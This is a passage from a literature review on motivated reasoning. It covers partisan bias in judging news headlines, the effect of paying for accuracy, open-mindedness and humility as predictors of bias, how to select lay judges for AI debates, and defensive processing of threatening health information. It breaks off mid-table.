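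Both effects were small in these data. Reflection accounted for under 3% of the variation in discernment, and congeniality for about 4% of the variation in thresholds. However, each participant judged only five or six headlines of each kind, so the individual scores were noisy.

Pennycook and Rand had also presented the headlines as Facebook posts with the name of the website, so reflective participants might have noticed that the false ones came from sites they had never heard of. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, removed the sources and used 60 headlines. In their first experiment, with 373 Democrats and Republicans, participants who judged whether the headlines were true were about equally discerning on both sides and showed a large partisan acceptance bias. Those who instead said whether they would share each headline online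 were just as partisan, and no more willing to share true headlines than false ones.

In the second experiment, with 730 people, the researchers controlled how much participants reflected. Some had to give their first reaction within seven seconds, while others had to read carefully and think before answering. Among those judging truth, thinking improved discernment slightly but did not significantly change partisan bias. This is better evidence that reflection itself helps than the puzzle scores are, because people who do well on puzzles may also know more about the news.

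People cannot easily tell from their own confidence whether they are biased. In the first experiment, 77% rated themselves above average at spotting made-up news. Among those who judged whether news was true, the more confident participants were more discerning (r = 0.27) but also more partisan (r = 0.25).

### What the meta-analyses found

Two large meta-analyses have since combined many headline studies. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled individual answers from 31 American experiments. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined average ratings from 67 research articles. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

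| | Sultan and colleagues | Pfänder and Altay |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11,561 | 194,438 |
| Countries | 1 | 40 |
| Discernment | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.36) | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.22) |
| General tendency to doubt news | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.32 (0.24 to 0.39) |
| Effect of congeniality on discernment | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Effect of congeniality on acceptance | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.94) |

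The two columns use different units, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Pfänder and Altay's figures for congeniality come from only 14 of the articles. In both columns, congeniality clearly affects whether people accept a headline but has little or no effect on whether they can tell true headlines from false ones. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports similar results for statements by politicians, with an effect of about 0.66 on belief and 0.08 on discernment.

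People are also better at telling true news from false than public alarm about fake news might suggest. Sultan and colleagues' participants judged 68% of headlines correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In the papers for which Pfänder and Altay had individual participants' answers, about 80% of people rated true news as more accurate than false news.

The meta-analyses differ on whether people doubt news in general. Pfänder and Altay found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, and concluded that researchers should worry more about getting people to believe true news. In Sultan and colleagues' data, participants correctly judged 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones, so they showed no general tendency to doubt news.

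One possible reason is the form of the question. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the tendency to doubt was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 in studies that asked for a yes or no, and close to zero in studies with a seven-point scale. The selection of headlines matters too. Three of the articles used headlines that a program collected from news sites as they appeared, instead of stories fact-checkers had picked. Participants in those studies were less discerning and leaned toward believing what they read.

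This weakens another of Pfänder and Altay's conclusions, that people are too sceptical of uncongenial news but not too trusting of congenial news. On their measure, the tendency to doubt was 0.58 for uncongenial headlines and −0.20 for congenial ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. The gap of 0.78 between them is well established, but where zero falls depends on the scale and the headlines. With headlines taken straight from news sites, a gap of the same size might look like gullibility toward one's own side. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* likewise argues that gullibility is not the main source of false beliefs, though it also argues that partisan bias matters.

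Analytical people in Sultan and colleagues' data were more discerning, but congeniality also affected their thresholds slightly more than other people's (0.16, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24). On this second point, the results are consistent with Kahan's view. Batailler and colleagues found no such effect, and neither did the large representative study of numeracy. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small. Reflection may slightly increase partisan acceptance bias, but there is little sign that it reduces it.

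### Whether the threshold reflects a wish

Partisan acceptance bias sounds like proof that people believe what they want to believe. But a person who wants only to be accurate should also use different thresholds if she expects more of the congenial headlines to be true. In signal detection theory, the threshold that gives her the most correct answers is

c = −ln(odds) / d′

where the odds are how likely she thinks it, before reading, that a headline of that kind is true. The imaginary reader has thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 and a discernment of 1. These are the best thresholds for someone who expects 62% of congenial headlines and 38% of uncongenial ones to be true. A Democrat who thinks that Republicans lie more often could hold such expectations without any wish affecting how she judges each headline, and so could a Republican who thinks the reverse.

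The formula also implies that people who are bad at telling true from false should rely more on their expectations. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines without sources. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

| | Political headlines | Vaccine claims |
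|---|---|---|
| Discernment (d′) | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Overall threshold (c) | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Difference between the two thresholds | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Expecting about half of the congenial political headlines and 40% of the uncongenial ones to be true would be enough to justify the average bias. Few partisans would consider that extreme. For the vaccine claims, a person would have to expect about 60% of the congenial claims and just under a third of the uncongenial ones to be true. These are rough calculations from averages, and they show only that expectations could produce the bias. In both studies, half of the items on each side were true, but participants had no way of knowing that.

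*Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) reports three experiments with 961 people in the United States and Britain. Participants showed a strong bias toward claims that fitted their attitudes to the vaccines. How well they told true claims from false ones also depended on those attitudes.

Familiarity could also explain partisan bias, even if people have no wish for a claim to be true. In the six of Sultan and colleagues' studies that recorded it, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. People probably see more headlines that suit their side, so Sultan and colleagues suggest that familiarity could account for some or even all of the effect of congeniality. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) compared several countries and found that the thresholds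 for claims about the war in Ukraine also differed in line with the stories that dominated the local media. Repeated exposure could produce that pattern even in people with no stake in the war, though national loyalties could too.

Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 personality traits to look for the source of the bias. If it comes from a wish, it might be stronger in people with a great need to belong, and if it comes from firm prior beliefs, it might be stronger in narcissists, who tend to be overconfident. None of the traits predicted the bias reliably in both studies. Scores on the reflection puzzles didn't predict it either, although they did predict discernment.

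### Paying for correct answers

Participants may also call a headline that flatters their party true even though they doubt it, because they enjoy supporting their side and face no penalty for a wrong answer. Researchers call this partisan cheerleading or expressive responding. They test for it by paying some participants for correct answers and comparing them with participants who receive no such payment.

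In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) separated accuracy from partisan bias using survey questions instead of headlines. Republicans, for example, are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

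The second payment, for answering "don't know", matters because paying only for correct answers does not stop people who don't know the answer from cheerleading for their party. Suppose a question has five possible answers and a correct one earns $1. Someone who has no idea expects to earn 20 cents whichever she picks, so she may as well pick the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, picking the flattering answer costs her 10 cents on average. Much of the partisan gap therefore seems to have come from people who neither knew the answer nor firmly believed the partisan one.

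Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about the state of the economy. Supporters of the president's party usually describe it more favourably than opponents do. Paying respondents for accuracy and showing them an on-screen appeal to answer accurately each reduced this difference. Since the appeal offered no money, Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless prompted otherwise.

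Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information*, applied payments for accuracy to news headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. The payments made people better at telling true headlines from false ones and reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Paying people instead to identify headlines that their political allies would like made their judgements less accurate.

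Paying participants for accuracy can shrink the partisan gap even when their unpaid answers were sincere, so the part that disappears isn't necessarily partisan display, and the part that remains may not capture all the sincere belief. Payment can make people think harder. A Democrat may sincerely dismiss a true pro-Republican headline at first glance, then change her mind when money gives her a reason to look again. Paid participants may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they privately think the fact-checkers are wrong.

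The partisan gap that remains when people are paid for accuracy is also ambiguous. Some of it may still be display, because a committed partisan may value backing her party more than a small bonus. Sincere beliefs can also differ between the parties because of what people expect or have heard, as the calculation of thresholds shows. Thaler's experiment is more informative because it removed the influence of prior beliefs and rewarded accuracy, and it still found a partisan gap in trust. So wishes probably have some effect on what people sincerely believe, but unpaid surveys exaggerate how far apart the parties are. The exaggeration seems to be greater for questions about the economy and other political facts than for headlines.

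### What headlines leave out

A headline makes a claim, usually without giving evidence for it. The reader can judge it only by what she already knows and, if the researchers show it, the name of the source. Headline studies therefore measure how accurate her existing beliefs are, and are weak evidence of how she would weigh a study or an argument. A judge in an AI debate has two arguments to compare and can learn from them, so headline studies are most relevant to what the judge believes before the debate begins.

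The choice of headlines can also create or hide a bias. Suppose researchers replaced the imaginary reader's false congenial headlines with much sillier ones, and she believed only 16% of them instead of half. Her discernment for congenial headlines would rise from 1 to 2, and her threshold would move from −0.5 to 0. She would appear far more discerning about congenial headlines and much less biased, only because the headlines had changed.

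Researchers can guard against part of this by having Democrats and Republicans judge the same headlines. If the false pro-Democrat stories are unusually silly, they make congenial headlines easier for Democrats and uncongenial ones easier for Republicans, so the effect roughly cancels out with equal numbers from each party. The average partisan bias is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison between the parties. Sultan and colleagues found that Republicans were less discerning than Democrats, but they note that misinformation tends to favour conservative positions while true news tends to favour liberal ones. A Republican with the same skill and bias as a Democrat would then make more mistakes.

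Balancing the sample does not make the headlines representative of ordinary news. Most experiments use equal numbers of true and false stories, whereas most of the news people see is true. A high threshold for accepting a headline as true leads to more mistakes when most stories are true. With an even mix, the imaginary reader misjudges about 33 of every 100 uncongenial headlines. If 95% were true, she would misjudge about 48, nearly all of them true headlines that she rejected.

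## Survey studies of open-mindedness, humility and curiosity

Numeracy and reflection help people judge more claims correctly, but they do little to reduce partisan bias. Judging fairly may depend more on attitude than on skill. Psychologists have studied actively open-minded thinking, intellectual humility and science curiosity as possible attitudes that matter. They mostly measure these with questionnaires, then check whether people with high scores show less bias.

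Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. Jonathan Baron, who co-wrote *False Equivalence*, named it in the 1980s. Stanovich has been refining a questionnaire for it since 1997. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a version with 13 statements, which people rate from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". One of them is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions".

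Intellectual humility is the degree to which people recognise that their beliefs might be wrong. A typical survey item is "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong".

Science curiosity is a motivation to seek out scientific information for pleasure, according to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*. Researchers can measure it partly by behaviour, for example by offering people several news stories and seeing whether they pick the one about science.

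Open-mindedness, humility and curiosity are dispositions. They describe what people tend to do unprompted, while intelligence tests measure what people can do when the task is clear. Stanovich and Toplak point out that someone who can define a control group when asked may not think of one when a problem calls for it. Similarly, a very intelligent person may never doubt her own opinions, and someone who understands science well may never read about it for fun.

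The open-mindedness questionnaire is simple but predicts a lot. An earlier version correlated with scores on all 20 tests in a battery measuring rational thinking, and on 17 of them it improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. People with high scores are also less superstitious and believe fewer conspiracy theories. One would expect them to be less biased toward their own side too, since the questionnaire measures something very similar.

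### Open-mindedness and disagreement about climate change

Kahan and Corbin (2016) provide the most striking evidence against this expectation. As Stanovich and Toplak describe it, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Kahan and Corbin suggested that people use the abilities behind open-minded thinking to defend the positions they favour, much as motivated numeracy would predict. Stenhouse and colleagues (2018) found neither a wider nor a narrower gap among high scorers.

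Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, objects that their conclusion contradicts the definition of the trait. He thinks part of the result is a floor effect, a statistical artefact that arises when many answers sit at the bottom of a scale. Open-minded thinking might make everyone somewhat readier to accept that humans are warming the planet, but most conservatives might start so far below the lowest available answer that they still choose it. Only liberals' answers would then rise with open-mindedness, and the gap between the two groups would grow even though nobody had used their abilities to defend a position. Baron also suggests that open-mindedness may mainly influence which party people identify with.

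Opinions about climate change are a poor measure of fairness, whichever result is right. The political gap can widen among people who judge fairly but read different things, and it could narrow just because high-scoring conservatives defer to scientists more. Researchers need to give people evidence to evaluate to find out whether the open-minded ones treat it more evenly.

Several teams have tested whether open-minded people are less biased towards their own side, and the results reviewed by Stanovich and Toplak are discouraging. In a 2003 experiment, people asked to list arguments on an issue produced more for their own side than against it, and the imbalance was no smaller among those who scored high on open-mindedness. A 2007 study measured bias in the arguments people produced and in how they evaluated evidence. Neither measure correlated significantly with either of the two thinking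 dispositions tested. Eichmeier and Stenhouse (2019) had participants rate the strength of arguments and found that open-mindedness did not predict how far they favoured their own side.

The two studies by Hubeny and colleagues show the same thing with political headlines and vaccine claims. The table gives each trait's correlations with truth discernment and partisan acceptance bias.

| | Discernment, politics | Discernment, vaccines | Bias, politics | Bias, vaccines |
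|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Hubeny and colleagues found that open-minded people were clearly better at telling true claims from false ones. Contrary to their prediction, open-minded people were also slightly more biased on politics, but accounting for party removed most of that correlation, leaving 0.05. On vaccines, the correlation between open-mindedness and bias was negative and not significant.

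### Stanovich's explanation

Stanovich uses the term "myside bias" for the tendency to search for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one wants to be true. He argues that it differs from almost every other bias psychologists study in that neither intelligence nor open-mindedness strongly predicts it.

He and Toplak contrast myside bias with belief bias, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with logic. For example, many people accept the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Open-minded people make this kind of mistake less often. However, nobody is attached to the claim that roses are alive, so it is easy to set aside for a moment. Myside bias concerns convictions, which are beliefs that people hold with strong feeling and often connect with their moral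 values. Many convictions cannot be checked directly. Official figures can show whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but not whether Americans spend too much on it.

The habits that the questionnaire measures may not be enough for people to set aside a conviction. Alternatively, people may never notice a conflict. A careful reader often senses that something is wrong when solving a logic puzzle, but may not when reading a weak argument for a cherished view. Baron has similarly suggested that people can sincerely endorse open-minded thinking and practise it on most subjects, yet fail to apply it where they are strongly committed.

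Stanovich goes further and says that people who are very biased on one subject are not usually very biased on another. He thinks bias depends more on the belief than on the person, because some beliefs provoke bias in almost anyone who holds them. If there is no general trait of being unbiased, judges cannot be chosen for it.

Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, provide a recent test. They gave 1,359 Germans 20 factual statements about climate and energy or about migration and crime, and asked whether each was true. For about half, the correct answer suited the political left (Arctic summer ice really did cover about a third more area in 1980). For the others it suited the right (building an electric car really does take more energy than building a petrol one). The bias score is

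b′ = z(share correct where the truth suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)

A person who gets 84% of the first kind right and 50% of the second has a score of about 1, which indicates a bias to the right.

The direction of people's bias was moderately consistent across the two subjects (a correlation of 0.35), but its strength, regardless of direction, was hardly consistent (0.10). Formal education did not predict the overall strength of bias (0.01), and people who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (0.15). These results fit Stanovich's view.

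One weakness of the measure of strength is that it treats a score of zero as fair. The average participant scored 0.50 to the right on migration and 0.23 to the left on climate. Easier right-leaning facts about migration are a more likely explanation than Germans as a whole being biased in opposite directions on the two subjects. If so, a fair person would not have scored zero on either subject, and the correlation of 0.10 partly reflects how hard the questions were. Each subject also had only ten statements, which makes individual scores noisy. People may therefore be somewhat more consistent than the correlation indicates. And since participants saw no evidence, their scores depend on what they had already heard as well as on how they judge.

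Another explanation of Stanovich's paradox, which he and Toplak partly accept, is that much of what psychologists record as myside bias may not be an error. Making Ruth and Carl more open-minded, for example, would have changed their opposite ratings only if it also changed their starting beliefs. If many participants resemble them, researchers should not expect open-mindedness to predict lopsided ratings, and the mistake would be to use such ratings as a test of fairness.

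### How the wording favours some people

The questionnaire's wording is also a problem. Until recently, many items asked about "beliefs", as in "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". This item doesn't name a belief, so each person has to think of one. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that a secular person thinks of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agrees, while a religious person thinks of God and hesitates. The secular person might hesitate too if the item mentioned her vote against Donald Trump.

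Short questionnaires with many such items produced startlingly strong correlations between open-mindedness and religiosity, of about −0.6 to −0.7. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies with 1,692 people that used an eight-item scale. The items used the word "beliefs" in the first study and "opinions" in the other two. According to Stanovich and Toplak, changing the word weakened the correlation with religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. They admit they were slow to see the problem in their own scale. The item writers were all secular, and Stanovich and Toplak think they would have noticed sooner if religious people had scored as more open-minded.

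Even with better wording, liberals score higher than conservatives on open-mindedness, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. This makes it hard to interpret studies that measure good judgement by agreement with scientists on a subject like climate change. Open-minded people may agree because they weigh evidence well, or because more of them are liberal and liberals agree anyway.

In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak try to separate open-mindedness from liberalism. They asked about 680 people whether they agreed with nine doubtful claims that appeal to the left. One was that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners, which 46% of the sample endorsed to some degree. Liberals were more likely to endorse each claim. Open-minded people were more liberal than average, but they were significantly less likely to endorse five of the claims and not significantly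 more likely to endorse any.

The questionnaire therefore measures something other than liberalism, though it is less clear that it measures fairness. All nine claims leaned left, so the study cannot show whether open-minded liberals judge them as harshly as equally doubtful claims from the right. Open-minded people may just dislike sweeping statements. However, they were also better at telling real conspiracies from imaginary ones (r = 0.36), which general doubt would not explain. But this skill is truth discernment, and the Hubeny studies show that people can have more of it without being any less partisan.

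### Intellectual humility

The results for intellectual humility are more hopeful. Bowes, Costello and colleagues, in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, measured intellectual humility and political myside bias in two samples, of 498 and 477 people. In both samples, people with more intellectual humility showed less bias, on several topics and with more than one measure of bias. The relationship was equally strong on the left and the right, and it remained after the researchers accounted for general humility.

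In Hubeny and colleagues' studies, the correlations with bias were in the same direction but small, and neither was statistically significant. The correlation in the politics study strengthened to −0.17 and became clearly significant after they adjusted for party. The two sets of results are compatible if the true relationship is weak. With 274 and 222 participants, the unadjusted results cannot rule out a correlation of about −0.2, but even that would account for only 4% of the variation in bias between people.

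A correlation also doesn't show that humble people handle evidence more fairly, because they may just hold weaker opinions. Ruth, who began at 80%, came to trust the two sources at 0.63 and 0.33. A more tentative reader who began at 65% and reasoned in the same way would end at 0.56 and 0.41. The gap between the second reader's ratings would be half as large, and a researcher would probably describe that reader as less biased. The difference between fairness and weak opinions may not matter to someone choosing a judge, because a person with a weaker opinion has less to overcome. It does matter to anyone hoping to teach humility, since lessons that made people unsure of well-founded beliefs would also reduce this kind of bias.

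Bowes said in PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias* (2022) that the study did not recruit political extremists. She also said it remains unclear why humility goes with less bias. The possible reasons she mentioned were less anger at opponents, a stronger wish to be accurate and more empathy.

### Science curiosity

Curiosity is unusual among these traits because the evidence for it includes an experiment as well as survey correlations. Many people would call themselves curious to look good, so in 2017 Kahan, Landrum and colleagues measured curiosity indirectly. They hid questions about science among questions about other interests, such as sport and entertainment, and combined the answers with people's choices of what to read.

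People who scored high on curiosity were less polarized than others on contentious science-related issues. This surprised the researchers, because curious people also tend to understand science better, and Kahan's earlier work had linked that understanding to greater polarization.

Kahan describes an experiment in which participants saw two headlines, one reporting evidence for human-caused climate change and one reporting evidence against it, and chose which story to read. The two versions of the experiment differed in which headline announced a surprise. Most people prefer news that fits their views, but highly curious people tended to choose the story that went against their views when its headline announced a surprise.

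This is an advantage over the other two scales, because the outcome was something people did. In Taber and Lodge's experiment, knowledgeable participants took most of their arguments from like-minded sources, so a trait that makes people look at the other side's evidence would be valuable. But people may still judge a story unfairly after choosing to read it. A curious reader might open an article about a surprising finding, enjoy it, and decide that it must be wrong. Curious people may also be drawn more to novelty than to balance. If so, they would neglect the other side's evidence when it was familiar, and a debater could win their attention by making a weak argument sound unexpected.

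The evidence on curiosity is narrower than the evidence on humility, which held across several topics and samples, or on open-mindedness, which several laboratories have tested. The same team built the curiosity scale and ran the experiment, which used a single topic. The survey finding has the same limitation as the climate studies of open-mindedness, because less polarized opinions do not show how people reached them.

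### Choosing judges by these traits

Suppose an organisation wants lay people to judge disputes between two AI systems and can turn most applicants away. It needs to know only whether the people it picks will judge better than those it rejects, not whether open-mindedness causes good judgement.

The correlations in Hubeny and colleagues' studies allow a rough estimate of the effect of selecting applicants for these traits. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of applicants for open-mindedness will average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their discernment on vaccine claims should then average about 1.5 instead of 1.2. For a judge with a neutral threshold, that means about 78% correct answers instead of 73%. On political headlines, accuracy would rise from about 60% to 64%. These gains are worth having, but partisan bias would stay about the same. Selecting for humility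 would do little for accuracy, but if the adjusted correlation of −0.17 is taken at face value, it would reduce the difference between people's thresholds for congenial and uncongenial political headlines from 0.66 to about 0.51.

Selecting for open-mindedness would also change the politics of the group. Stanovich and Toplak report a correlation of 0.36 between open-mindedness and liberalism, so about two-thirds of the selected judges would be more liberal than the average applicant. If they are as partisan as other applicants, their combined verdicts would lean further left than a random group's. The organisation could avoid this by selecting the highest scorers among liberals and conservatives separately.

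Questionnaire answers are also easy to fake. Anyone who wants the job can see that they should disagree with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Even sincere answers may not mean much, because they show only that a person endorses a principle. In *Considering the opposite*, imagining the opposite result reduced bias more than an appeal to be fair did, and any judge could imagine the opposite result, whatever their questionnaire score.

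A test of what applicants do would be harder to fake. In one such test, the Ideological Turing Test, people have to give their opponents' reasons as convincingly as the opponents would. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tried it with 1,200 people from opposite sides of three British controversies. A person passed if her opponents agreed with the argument she gave for their side at least as much as with arguments from their own side. The two sides generally understood each other well. A judge who can state both cases has at least understood them, though she may still favour her own when she weighs them.

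Stolp and colleagues' statements would be a more direct test of bias. Stanovich and Toplak recommend a similar test, in which researchers find out what a person believes about a disputed issue, give her evidence against that belief, and see how she handles it. If bias depends more on the belief than on the person, researchers have to test people on the subject of the dispute. Someone who judges evidence about energy fairly may not do so when the subject is immigration, and neither result would help much in predicting how she would judge a dispute over a medical treatment.

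## Experiments with personally threatening health information

Someone who reads that her daily coffee may be making her ill has a reason to hope the research is wrong, whatever her politics. Defensive processing means discounting health information because it threatens the person who receives it. Experiments on it are a useful comparison with the political experiments because the motive is personal rather than partisan, and because researchers can sometimes assign the motive at random, which they cannot do with party affiliation. For example, they can tell a randomly chosen half of their participants that a medical test has gone badly.

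Kahan argues that it can be rational for people to side with their group on climate change, because one citizen's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. But a patient who wrongly dismisses her own diagnosis can die as a result, so if patients also discount unwelcome evidence, his argument doesn't explain why.

High personal stakes make people read more carefully. Kunda reviews experiments in which students read arguments for unwelcome policies, such as raising college tuition. Students who expected the policy to affect them paid more attention to the quality of the arguments than other students did, so strong arguments persuaded them more and weak ones less. Kunda points out that they could still have been biased, since they may have rated the strong arguments lower than people who liked the conclusion would have. Most of these experiments couldn't test this because they included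 nobody who liked the conclusion.

### Caffeine and disease

The simplest test compares people who are at risk with people who are not. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. But smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read the report, and that may be why they smoked.

Kunda tried to rule out this kind of explanation in an experiment published in 1987. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so were most at risk if the article was true, were less convinced than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men, although they presumably had much the same prior beliefs about caffeine as women. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

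This is much better evidence than the comparison of smokers with non-smokers, though personal experience could still explain part of it. A woman who has drunk five cups a day for years without falling seriously ill has some evidence that caffeine does not cause serious disease in women. A man who drinks as much does not have that evidence. The woman could still have a mild condition without noticing.

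In a 1992 experiment on caffeine and disease, Liberman and Chaiken also found that people at risk thought the evidence was weaker than others did. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) cite both experiments as evidence that health messages are often least persuasive to the people they most concern.

In a 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda, participants read a detailed account of a study that found either that caffeine sped up a serious disease, which threatened heavy consumers, or that it slowed the disease down, which threatened light consumers. Heavy consumers doubted the first version more and light consumers doubted the second more, so the result can't be explained by heavy consumers being harder to convince in general. Threatened participants listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and thought less of its sample size, its reliance on self-reports and the prestige of the institution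 behind it. They still recognised which parts of the study were stronger than others, but rated all of them lower.

The two groups may have held different beliefs about caffeine before the experiment, since people who think coffee is good for them probably drink more of it. Kunda replies that prior beliefs cannot explain all such findings, because the few researchers who tried to rule out this explanation got similar results. That is a reasonable argument about the research as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the bias in any one experiment came from prior beliefs.

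### The invented enzyme deficiency

Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle avoided these differences in 1986 by deciding at random who would face the threat. They gave participants a laboratory test for an enzyme deficiency that they had invented and described as a possible health risk. Those who tested positive rated the deficiency as less serious and the test as less accurate than the others did. A second study in 1988 found the same.

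Other people's reactions also affect how worrying a result seems. In *Coping With Health Threat*, students tested positive for an enzyme deficiency in the presence of a companion who was secretly working for the experimenters. They worried less if the companion made light of the condition. What they intended to do about the result depended instead on whether the companion had also tested positive, which affected how common they thought the deficiency was.

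Ditto and Lopez (1992) measured behaviour as well as opinions. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the procedure. Participants put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which implied that the second group had the deficiency. They watched the strip for much longer than the first group before accepting the result, retested themselves more often and were more doubtful of the test.

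### What random assignment leaves unexplained

Random assignment rules out explanations based on prior differences between the groups. On average, people given bad results started out no healthier, no better informed and no more suspicious of medical tests than people given good ones.

To someone who feels healthy, a bad result is both unwelcome and surprising. Kunda notes that college students tend to think they are healthier than average. Both groups started with that belief, but only the bad result contradicted it. Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to political experiments that switch a study's conclusion.

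Suppose participants think that one person in ten has the deficiency and that the test is right 90% of the time. Of every 100 people tested, 9 will correctly test positive and another 9 will wrongly test positive. Someone who tests positive should therefore think the result only 50% likely to be right and has good reason to test again, while someone who tests negative has little reason to, because that result is almost 99% likely to be right.

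Surprise can also explain the longer wait. Suppose now that the strip is always right, but that one that is going to turn green has a 50% chance of doing so in each ten-second period. An unbiased person stops watching when she is 95% sure of the result. She can stop after about 11 seconds without a change if green means she has the deficiency, but has to wait about 74 seconds if green means she is healthy, because she then began by expecting the strip to change. She might also reasonably conclude that a deficiency she never noticed cannot be very serious.

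These figures are invented, and the participants may well have been defensive. But a sensible person who thought she was healthy would also be expected to show every reaction that Ditto and his colleagues recorded. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to study people who receive bad news they expected or unexpected good news.

In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner studied people at a community health screening who learned their real cholesterol levels on two occasions. They devalued a bad first result only if they had not expected it, and a bad second result only if it was inconsistent with the first. They did not accept good news unconditionally either. These findings fit an explanation based on surprise better than the idea that people dismiss whatever they dislike.

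Renner's finding does not rule out the possibility that people's wishes affected their judgments. Kunda argues that people believe what they want only if they can justify it, and someone with two bad results in a row has little basis for disputing them. Renner also could not assign cholesterol levels, so the people who expected bad news may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, some may have had months to get used to the idea of having high cholesterol.

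### When people doubt their own risk

*Testing Explanations for Skepticism of Personalized Risk Information* describes a 2023 study in which 356 people, recruited in places such as barbershops and churches, received a personal estimate of their risk of diabetes. Forty-two percent accepted the estimate, 40% thought their risk was higher and 18% thought it was lower. If people mostly reject health information because it frightens them, those who disbelieved the estimate should usually have thought their risk was lower.

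Many people also disbelieve estimates of their cancer risk. According to the review *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, 87% of people could recall their estimate immediately after receiving it, but fewer than half believed it. Up to 71% thought their risk was higher than the estimate. Defensive processing cannot be the main reason people reject an estimate as too low.

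The diabetes study found some support for a motive among the minority who thought their risk was lower than the estimate they were given. They tended to have received higher estimates and to feel worse about the information. The link with higher estimates is weak evidence, because anyone who sticks to a middling view of their own risk will be below a high estimate and above a low one. The link with feeling worse is more suggestive, but the researchers did not control how people felt. Education, numeracy and ability to read graphs did not explain the scepticism.

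Research on fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into healthier habits, is similarly unsettled. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* calls the effect of defensive reactions "an unresolved issue". It describes a study of cigarette warning labels in which people who responded constructively reported more negative emotion than people who responded badly, which the researchers had not expected. It also cites Mongeau, a reviewer who thought the field had hardly progressed since 1984, when he and a colleague wrote that no existing explanation of fear appeals fitted the evidence.

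Threat may affect what information people look for more clearly than how they judge it. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely told some participants that they could not tolerate a food additive. Participants then chose links from a page of invented search results. Those given the diagnosis picked more links with good news, such as that the intolerance protects against diabetes, and fewer with bad news, such as that it weakens the immune system, than those given no diagnosis. Surprise does not obviously explain this preference for good news, though it might make someone read more about a diagnosis.

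### Self-affirmation

A better way to isolate the motive is to reduce the threat without changing what people know, which self-affirmation attempts to do. The theory is that people want to see themselves as good and sensible, and news that their habits are dangerous threatens that view. Reminding them of something else they value about themselves should make the news easier to accept. For example, a smoker who has just thought about being a good parent has less need to deny that smoking causes cancer.

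In one common self-affirmation exercise, participants choose a value from a list and write about why it matters to them. Another, the Kindness Questionnaire, has ten questions that nearly everyone can answer yes to, such as whether they have ever been considerate of another person's feelings. Neither exercise gives information about the disease, so neither should change how an unbiased reader judges the evidence. When its designers first used the questionnaire in 1998, women who drank caffeine showed less bias in handling information about caffeine and breast disease after completing it.

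Two meta-analyses combined experiments of this kind. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (Epton et al., 2015) pooled 144 tests, and *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (Sweeney and Moyer, 2015) pooled 16 studies. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Epton and colleagues | Sweeney and Moyer |
|---|---|---|
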